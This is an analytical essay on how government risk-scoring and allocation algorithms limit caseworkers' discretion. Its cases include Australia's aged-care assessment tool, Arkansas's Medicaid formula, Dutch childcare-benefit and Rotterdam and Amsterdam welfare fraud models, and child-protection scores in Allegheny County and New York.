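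The override also affects the budget, because the government cannot predict what the programme will cost if assessors can raise people's levels. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the government meant the tool to bring consistency, but argues that many of the programme's features, whatever their purpose, also ration care and limit public spending. Rationing is a legitimate task for a government with a fixed budget, but it is a different aim from consistency, and a perfectly consistent formula can still set every level too low.

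### "To run the algorithm"

At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, called them "a point of check and balance within the assessment". She said the assessor decided "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the record accurately represented the person, but did not decide the algorithm's outcome.

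The task her answer describes can prevent a bad result, for example when a delegate notices that an assessor has left out a fall or misread a memory test. But a delegate who starts the calculation and vouches for the data is not choosing between level 4 and level 5. The act gives delegates the power to decide the level, and on Atkinson's account nobody who handles the case uses judgement to decide it.

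When senators asked who had decided to use an algorithm and remove the override, officials answered that the government had. Ministers and the people who wrote the formula decided in advance what everyone with a given set of answers would get. Bovens and Zouridis meant something close to this when they called such design choices a form of legislation. So if a daughter asks the delegate why her father got level 4, the delegate can defend the answers on the form but had no part in deciding what level those answers would produce.

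Outside the hearing, after press reports that the tool was producing cruel results, a department spokesperson also said that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on what assessors first record. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to mean that any error must be the assessor's. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the input might be right and the output still entirely wrong.

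Ryan has the stronger argument. A formula can fail because the facts entered are false or because the formula itself is poor, and the department's statement addresses only false facts. The government's later action also supports her. On 3 June 2026 it announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can advance within months. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool had repeatedly failed to identify such cases as urgent. If filling in the forms more carefully could have fixed this, a new pathway would probably not have been needed.

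Such faults are also harder to find when staff cannot override a result. Supervisors in Allegheny County leave a record of disagreement with the software when they reject a default, but a delegate who approves a level under protest leaves no such record. The department could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result.

### Arkansas's formula for care hours

The US state of Arkansas had made a similar change ten years earlier. Its Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, covers home help for disabled and elderly people who might otherwise need a nursing home. State nurses used to assess each person and set the weekly hours by their own judgement. In 2016 the state switched to a formula. Nurses still assessed each person, asking more than 200 questions, but software used the answers to place the person in a group with a fixed number of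 hours, which the nurse could not increase.

The state made an argument similar to the Australian one, that nurses had differed too much and a formula would treat everyone alike. Many people lost hours of help. In The Verge in 2018, Lecher described Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

Lecher also gives an example of a correct answer that misleads. An assessor answering a question about foot problems recorded none for a person whose foot had been amputated. Any nurse free to set the hours would have known how to interpret that answer. The litigation also revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected Dobbs, and a nurse could not have prevented that error by filling in the form more carefully.

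Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several recipients. In 2017 a state judge temporarily barred the state from using the formula for them, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November. In May 2018 the judge ruled the formula invalid because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state later switched to another assessment method.

The court ruled on how Arkansas had adopted the formula and did not have to decide whether it allotted hours better or worse than the nurses had. A state that follows the correct procedure may still be able to bind its nurses to a calculation.

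### Reviews, edits and an override bill

In Australia, an older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests for review in the first seven months or so after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year. The monthly rate was therefore around ten times higher. The missing override may not explain all of the increase, since a new act, a new programme and new charges began on the same day.

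The results are harder to interpret. At the Senate hearing, officials said that 24 (13%) of the first 181 completed reviews had led to a different decision. By early June the department had completed 606 reviews. It had affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those 224. Applicants had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 cases unexplained.

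That share is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are those with the strongest complaints. The number of requests is small compared with the more than 200,000 assessments the department counted in 2024–25, but many older people may accept a wrong level because they are too unwell to contest it or don't know that they can. The totals also don't separate cases in which an assessor entered something wrongly from those in which the formula gave a poor result for someone who was described accurately.

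The department's first remedy was to let the entries in an assessment be corrected. Until the end of June 2026, an assessment was locked once the assessor finalised it, even if someone later found a mistake. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that from 29 June delegates could return an assessment for amendment and compare the original result with the new one. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround" that would spare the department from admitting a problem.

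Editing helps when an assessor has forgotten something. It may also give staff some informal power over the level, as clerks in Poland had over the profile. A delegate who sees that the result is too low can send the form back, the assessor can look again at the borderline answers, and both can see whether the level has moved. No source shows that this happens. If it did, it would be worse than an open override in one respect, because the file would contain altered facts about the person instead of a stated disagreement with the formula.

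Senators wanted to restore the override itself. A bill introduced by the opposition's health spokesperson, Anne Ruston, would let qualified assessors vary the result on clinical grounds. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool had been used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the result was wrong could ask for a new assessment. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes the bill as aimed at cases in which the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The examples show that problems exist, but they are a poor guide to how common those problems are, because the group's members earn more when clients have more funding.

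The bill passed the Senate on 2 July 2026; only the governing Labor Party opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls both figures unsubstantiated. They also seem inconsistent with Rae's claim that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Reassessing everyone who asked would itself be expensive, but a cost that high suggests that the government expected assessors to raise a great many people's levels. That could mean that assessors are too generous or that the formula is too strict.

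On the same day Rae promised that a delegate who doubted a result would be able to refer the case to the System Governor (the head of the department), who could then use discretion. Ruston answered that only legislation would guarantee a human decision.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had earlier found the unlawful payment cancellations, published an investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He also confirmed that the law still gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, so Ruston's bill had not taken effect by then.

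Much of the report concerns secrecy. Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turns answers into results, and the Ombudsman called it a "technological black box". A year earlier, in the internal email about the equations, a department official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Experts can inspect regression equations, as the official said, but only once they are published. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report appeared, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

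He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the earlier automated debt scheme. One was that people should be able to have an automated decision reviewed, get a plain explanation of it, and see the rules and algorithms behind it. The other was that a watchdog should monitor such decisions.

In its defence, the department pointed to the 22,000 trial assessments and to the 200,000 from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

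He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. His findings support the complaint that the department gave a formula final authority without explaining it or providing a way around it, but they do not show that assessors would have set better levels. Finding that out would require having assessors and the algorithm classify the same people, then checking how those people managed with the help they got. The government has announced an independent review of both the classification and the priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

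The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. Liao reports that under this process assessors can change what they enter, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

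The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. If the route follows Rae's outline from July, delegates will be able to refer a case but not decide it, and the head of the department, far from anyone who has met the person, will have the power to depart from the formula. How useful that power is will depend on how many cases the department can handle. If delegates referred just 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive 2,000 cases, about twice the number of review requests it had received by June 2026, when 383 were still unanswered.

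## When the score chooses whom the caseworker investigates

An Australian delegate cannot change a home-care level, but a fraud investigator can usually close a flagged case without taking action. Agencies therefore argue that a flag decides nothing. Amsterdam made this argument for Smart Check, a model it tested on welfare applications in 2023. In *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, officials wrote that the algorithm "only advises" whether an application needs further investigation and that employees make every decision after that. New York City's child-protection agency and the British benefits department have defended their models in much the same way.

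This argument assumes not only that a human makes the final decision, but also that an investigation does no harm to someone who has done nothing wrong. The investigator must open the file with no more suspicion than they would have of anyone else, and must notice if the flag was a mistake. If all of that is true, a mistaken flag wastes some of the agency's time but does the claimant no harm. Courts have addressed the legal side of the question in the Dutch SyRI judgment and the European SCHUFA ruling, but whether these assumptions hold is a question of fact.

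Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home, which avoided selection but intruded on all of them. An agency that checks only some people has to choose them, whether at random, from tip-offs, on a caseworker's hunch or with a model, and each method can pick the wrong people.

### What an investigation costs

Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit a home unannounced. Payments may arrive late while they investigate. More than half of the investigations into applications find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. He said in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

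Investigators in Rotterdam reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly. She had done nothing wrong, and she said the investigations had damaged her mental and physical health. One case cannot show how common such harm is, but it does show that a check can harm an innocent person.

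A check can also help the person being checked. Rotterdam's officials said they wanted to find out early when people's circumstances changed, before an overpayment grew into a large debt or someone went too long on too little money. Whether a check helps or harms depends largely on what officials are allowed to do when they find a small mistake.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance. The tax authority's benefits office later works out their entitlement and reclaims any excess. In 2013 the office began using a model to score the risk that new applications and changes were incorrect, hoping to catch mistakes before parents ran up large repayments. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and described it in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

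The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model assigned points to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider, and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. An employee told the regulator that staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand each month, but the office had said in writing that staff checked, in principle, every application above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that.

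One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The scorecard for May 2018 adds 8 points for one answer and subtracts 1 for the other. The office's director said not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to foreigners. Applicants whose nationality was missing from the file also got 8 points. The director added that foreign nationality alone could not produce a high score.

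The model ignored which foreign nationality an applicant had, and it counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. The scorecards contain no indicator for dual nationality, although officials did look up second nationalities when they searched for organised fraud. News reports often fail to distinguish the two. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), for instance, lists dual nationality as a risk factor in the scandal.

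Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because a foreigner must live in the Netherlands lawfully to claim. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, the relevant fact. The regulator concluded that the office could have used less intrusive data and that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

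Staff who checked a selected file could not see which indicators had produced its score. An official who knew that the problem was a nursery 80 kilometres from the family's home could have asked about that and cleared the file. Without that information, officials knew only that the application was among the month's riskiest, so they had to look for anything that might be wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials asked parents for more evidence but consistently refused to explain what was missing or incorrect. Some officials may not have known why the file had been selected.

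That is hardly a neutral starting point, although nobody measured how suspicious the staff were. Agencies can handle this differently. Allegheny County, for example, hides the score from its investigators. According to Lighthouse Reports, Copenhagen investigates only 13% of the cases that Denmark's national data unit flags, so a flag there does not amount to an accusation. Researchers have separately tested whether people in general show automation bias, which means giving a computed result too much weight.

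### How small errors became large debts

The immediate effect of a high score could be a delay in payment. The regulator found that the office could withhold a new payment until the parent had sent documents and an employee had approved them, after which the office paid the arrears. Amnesty International gives a more severe account, in which the office suspended benefits for anyone selected. Either a delay or a suspension could hurt a family with no savings, but the debts of tens of thousands of euros came from the rules on recovering benefits.

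The office could reclaim all the benefit a parent had received if the childcare contract lacked a signature, or if the parent paid their own share of the costs late or not in full. The state paid up to 96% of the costs for parents on low incomes. A parent with childcare bills of €15,000 a year might receive €14,400 and owe the provider the other €600. If she paid only €500 of that, the office could demand the whole €14,400 back, immediately and in one sum.

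Poorer parents owed more because they had received more, and they appear to have been more likely to get a high score. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* cites a finding by the broadcaster RTL that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000.

A fixed rule then made matters worse. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had to repay more than €3,000, or had received over €10,000 in a year, the office automatically classed her conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent, and she lost the right to repay in instalments. The office used the €3,000 limit to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The rule involved no risk score, but it replaced any examination of whether the parent had meant to cheat.

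Officials also selected people without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. A special team looked for organised fraud, mostly at childcare agencies. The tax authority had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming money whether or not the accusations were correct.

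The model probably chose only a minority of the victims. According to Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. At 100 files a month, staff would have checked 7,200 of the model's selections in that time. Even if every one of those parents was innocent, they would make up only about a fifth of the total. The share could be larger if staff checked every file scored above 0.8. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks of any kind. The discrimination therefore extended beyond one indicator.

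A parliamentary inquiry reached a similarly broad conclusion in 2024. According to BTW Media, it traced the failure to all three branches of the state: laws that left officials little room, an administration that treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and courts that upheld harsh results. A more accurate model would not have solved this, because it would have found more of the missing signatures, and under the same rules more parents would have lost everything.

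The flag still mattered because it determined which of the many parents with flawed paperwork had those rules applied to them. If two mothers made the same mistake, the one with the lower score would keep her benefit because the system approved it automatically.

The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after the government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had been paid. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself. The government has since published forecasts and progress reports, but BTW Media cautions that these do not prove every affected family has received full redress. DutchNews (2022) reported that the regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over its use of nationality data and the finance ministry €3.7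 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Some wrong flags are discovered when an investigator finds nothing and closes the case. This check works poorly when the person has to prove her innocence without knowing the accusation, as the Dutch parents did. The opposite error is harder to discover, because when a model gives a low score to an incorrect claim, nobody opens the file and the claim stays in the records as correct.

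Two hypothetical neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants and 100 incorrect claims. An agency checks 300 claimants in the first and 100 in the second, chosen at random, and finds 30 and 10 incorrect claims. If its analysts count every unchecked claim as correct, including the 160 that aren't, they'll calculate error rates of 3% for the first neighbourhood and 1% for the second. An agency using a model trained on those figures will send still more investigators to the first neighbourhood, where they'll find more errors and seem to confirm the model.

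Analysts can avoid that mistake by training only on claims that somebody has checked. In the example, they would then find the correct rate of 10% in both neighbourhoods. But this works only if the checks were random. If investigators visited the second neighbourhood only after tip-offs, and 40 of the 100 claims they checked there were wrong, its residents would look four times as risky as those of the first.

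From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The training data came from people the city had already investigated. The city had chosen some of them at random and others through anonymous tips or themed campaigns, such as a check on all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found from internal documents that about half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Age was the model's most important variable, and being younger raised the score.

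Random checks are the best protection because they give every claim a chance of being examined, and so reveal what the model misses. But at Rotterdam's rate, 79 of every 100 people chosen at random would go through an investigation that found nothing.

The British Department for Work and Pensions has no such programme for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, although it uses a machine-learning model there. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a letter in which the department told members of parliament that fraud in advances had fallen from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. The two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether fraud fell and whether the model contributed to any fall.

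### Inside Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities how their fraud models worked, and only Rotterdam handed over the code and the model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in a web file of charts.

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. It combined 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, and each new tree corrected errors made by the earlier ones. The city referred people in the top tenth of scores for investigation, on average about 1,000 a year.

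Some of the inputs were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a claimant's appearance. In an example from Lighthouse Reports, a caseworker notes signs of low self-esteem. The caseworker might think the claimant needs support, but the note could raise the claimant's fraud score. Staff who had no say in the final ranking were therefore helping to produce it, possibly without realising.

To measure the effect of a characteristic, the reporters copied the records and changed one entry for everyone. To test sex, for example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, ran both copies through the model, and compared how many people crossed the high-risk threshold. Women were 1.25 times as likely to cross it as men. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to cross it as people with good Dutch. When the reporters combined several characteristics, a migrant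 mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a person with the opposite traits.

These tests prove that the model treated otherwise identical people differently. The reporters could not determine whether it was wrong about how often each group broke the rules, because they had no investigation results by group. Even if the groups did differ in how often they broke the rules, the city would have had to justify investigating someone for speaking poor Dutch. Rotterdam reached similar conclusions in its own tests and acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

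The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%, and two in three people flagged would still have done nothing wrong. One expert who reviewed the performance data called the model "essentially random guessing". That description is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but such a small gain is a weak reason to search somebody's home.

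Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* that variables such as low literacy could produce biased results and that the safeguards were insufficient. Auditors also found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article carried by Rainforest Journalism Fund. People who don't know they were flagged cannot point out that the flag is wrong. The city suspended the algorithm in 2021.

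### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more errors among them, and hoped to treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. The model used only 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

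It also divided the handling of flagged applications among several people. An enforcement employee would first check whether the application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and someone in the income department would make the decision. Staff received training and instructions not to trust the model too much, and caseworkers could still refer applications that the model had not flagged.

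The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The city dropped some variables in response, including age, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

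In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures, which show why the size of a bias depends on how one measures it.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
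| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Both results can be true because the groups differed in the share of applications that merited investigation, which the figures imply was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. While that difference remains, no adjustment to an imperfect model can make its results equal for both groups on every measure. The difference is partly a matter of opinion, since the city admitted that deciding which applications merited investigation had been subjective.

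Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, which spreads needless investigations evenly across groups. It weighted past cases differently in training depending on whether the applicant's nationality was Western. In tests, the gap in wrong flags nearly disappeared, but the gap in the last measure grew and full-time parents fared worse than before. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

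In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model, and the improvement disappeared. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers' process did, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

The model may have flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data, where more than half the cases merited investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so that threshold would have been too low for ordinary applicants. A higher one could have fixed the problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance because there were so few applications.

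The city had also examined its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often, and the model wrongly flagged the same groups more often in the pilot, so removing the model did not remove the bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". Some team members had wanted to test it for perhaps another year. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

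Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping was also a decision to return to a biased process. He was right, but that does not mean the city should have continued, because a model that finds no more errors than caseworkers offers little in return for the risk. Leaving the caseworkers' selection as it was, however, is difficult to defend. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. The city's Algorithm Register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications.

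### Selection for review in Britain and New York

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the figures differed by protected characteristics such as race and disability. The department gave none of the figures and answered that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to select Universal Credit claims for review and that staff would make all the decisions.

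The two statements are compatible because the DWP does not count a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether a claim is accurate, as a fraud investigation. The Dutch tax authority made a similar distinction and called its use of the risk model "supervision". For a claimant who has to produce documents, what the check is called matters less than what happens if a document is missing. The distinction also means that an agency can answer a question about fraud referrals without revealing how many people a model selected for other checks.

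Tech Monitor reported that department officials had already admitted to members of parliament that there was bias in the AI system they were developing for case reviews, which they said was still at an early stage. At another hearing, according to The Stack, the senior official Neil Couling promised that analysts who did not run the models would examine them, and that the department would publish results in its annual accounts. The October answer did not include any such results or say where to find them. In December 2025 officials told a UK parliamentary committee that they had money to continue the reviews for another year and extend them to pension credit.

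New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a predictive score since 2018 to choose child-protection cases for extra review. The agency says the public does not need to oversee its algorithms, because they only set priorities for staff. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a critical article that draws on an investigation by the news site The Markup, reports that the original model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent was abused as a child. The agency's own audit found "substantial variation" in the model between racial and ethnic groups, which the agency attributed partly to real differences and partly to bias.

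Unlike a fraud check, an extra review could help a family if the reviewer notices that a caseworker has been too harsh. The city's yearly disclosures lack detail on how caseworkers use the scores, so it is hard to tell how often that happens. But the model also counts a family's earlier contact with the agency, even when investigators found no abuse or neglect. A mother the agency investigated and cleared can therefore get a higher score the next time somebody reports her.

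## Role ambiguity: why caseworkers do not know what is expected of them

New York City has not explained in detail how its caseworkers use risk scores. In agencies that researchers have studied more closely, caseworkers were often unsure how they were supposed to use them. Organisational psychologists call this role ambiguity, which means that workers lack clear information about what their employer expects of them, what authority they have and what standard they will be judged by. Role conflict is a different problem, in which the expectations are clear but nobody could meet them all at once.

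Robert Kahn and four colleagues set out the ideas of role ambiguity and role conflict in *Organizational Stress* (1964). Rizzo, House and Lirtzman turned them into a questionnaire in *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (1970). Six of its 14 statements measure ambiguity and eight measure conflict, according to *Role Stress* (2022), a summary by QIC-WD, an American centre that studies the child-welfare workforce. Disagreeing with "I know what my responsibilities are" counts towards ambiguity, while agreeing with "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people" counts towards conflict. An adapted version, McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, includes another ambiguity item, "I feel certain how I will be evaluated for a raise or promotion."

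In managers' answers to the original questionnaire, role ambiguity and role conflict were statistically separate. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, later pooled 47 samples with 10,217 people and found a correlation of 0.42 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A job with one problem often has the other. People in ambiguous jobs were also more tense (0.47) and less satisfied (−0.46), but others rated their performance only slightly worse (−0.12). QIC-WD cites later pooled research that found a moderate link between ambiguity and performance.

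Both problems differ from a lack of skill or authority. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found that caseworkers in Wisconsin had no training in statistical thinking, although the law required them to enter data and work with the results. Those caseworkers needed training, whereas the Australian home-care delegates had a fairly clear role but lacked the authority to change a result. When a caseworker does not know whether she may set a score aside, her managers have to decide that before anyone can train her to do it.

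### Removal in two years and safety today

The most detailed evidence comes from Allegheny County's call-screening office. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours there with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AFST, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They also interviewed all 13. The group was small and came from one office, but the researchers could compare some of what people said with what they did.

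The AFST's score estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years, but the screeners were trying to judge whether the child was safe now. In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of the same workers ten ideas for redesigning the tool. They asked five of the workers whether the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assessed, and all five agreed. One screener said the job was "more safety than risk of removal".

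The risk score and the caller's report can conflict. A supervisor said that reports of teenagers skipping school score high when the family has a long history in county records, even though truancy does not put a 16-year-old in much danger. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative visiting the child. The county's records contained nothing about the visit, and staff sent the report for investigation.

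The designers created this difference deliberately because they thought screeners concentrated too much on the immediate allegation, and they wanted the score to make them consider the longer term as well. Kawakami and colleagues found that some screeners accepted this in principle but did not know how to do it. If a child seems safe today but the family scores 17, a screener may not know whether to order an investigation in the hope of preventing a removal next year, or to close the report because investigations are for present danger. A more accurate model would not resolve this uncertainty, because it is about the purpose of an investigation.

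One screener objected more fundamentally that the county's involvement itself raises the risk of removal "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". The developers' hospital data weaken this objection because they link high scores to injuries recorded outside the agency, but they provide no guidance on what a screener should do about a risk two years away.

A model's overall accuracy gives caseworkers little guidance either. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether two standard risk questionnaires could predict which children in a Midwestern agency would return to their parents. The best model built on questionnaire scores was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not go home. Its overall accuracy was still high because most children did go home. The sample for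 that questionnaire was small, at 145 families. Even so, a caseworker who saw only the overall accuracy would trust the model too much in the cases that ended in separation.

### Advice that managers count

Allegheny County has said that the AFST "does not replace clinical judgment". But screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that, in monthly meetings, the county's data team discussed how often staff had overridden the highest scores. The screeners and supervisors did not know whether there was an acceptable number of overrides, though in some months they felt they had exceeded it. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

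These accounts show what staff believed, but the county may never have set a limit. The belief was still enough to affect decisions. Some staff said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched this screener switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing the score, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low for the rules to require an investigation.

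Supervisors also had to deal with the caseworkers who carry out investigations, who sometimes complained that an investigation was needless. These caseworkers never see the score, so a supervisor could not easily explain why it had led to an investigation. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. This is role conflict, since the data team and the investigators were both clear about what they wanted. The supervisor needed someone senior to decide how many extra investigations the county was willing to pay for, and better instructions on reading the score would not have settled that.

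### Guessing what the score contains

The county publishes long technical reports about the AFST, but it deliberately told its own screeners little about the model. The designers feared that staff who knew how it worked would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

The screeners investigated the tool themselves. They bet on what a family's score would be, and they sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were right, such as that repeated reports raise a score, but others were wrong. They believed that adding people to a report raised the score, but additional children lowered it. They also thought that welfare records still counted, although the county had removed them in 2018. One supervisor ran the same report more than once and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. A screener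 compared relying on the tool to "religious faith".

A screener has to know what a score includes before she can add anything to it. In one case the score seemed to be high mainly because the report listed a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this, and staff overrode the score. But if a screener can't tell whether a father's record has affected the score, she may count it twice or discount it when it played no part. In Kawakami and colleagues' design interviews, all eight workers who saw a version that let them add or remove information expected it to help. Some wanted their supervisor to see both the original and adjusted scores, so that they would remain accountable for the change.

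Scores of about 10 to 14 caused a different difficulty. Workers said a score helped most when they were undecided, but they generally ignored scores in this range because they did not know how such a score should affect their decision. A 13 is not far above the middle of the scale, which may be a good reason to ignore it and decide based on the allegation. The county could have told screeners to do that, which would have given them the same freedom without wondering whether they had missed something.

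### A Danish prediction with no clear use

Denmark's national employment agency introduced a model that predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller interviewed job-centre caseworkers and spent nine hours observing meetings with unemployed people. The caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and its value was unclear to them and to the people it described. Someone may be out of work because of illness, a quarrel with a manager or a company's cutbacks, and a caseworker cannot tell from a high predicted risk which of these to address.

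The researchers also held a workshop in 2019 with about 35 caseworkers, of whom nine or ten had worked in job centres. The caseworkers discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on how far software should be involved in four decisions. On whether to request medical records, nine said an algorithm could decide and 14 said it could advise, and nobody ruled it out. On whether to move the client to a less demanding internship, one said an algorithm could decide, 13 said it could advise and seven said it should do neither.

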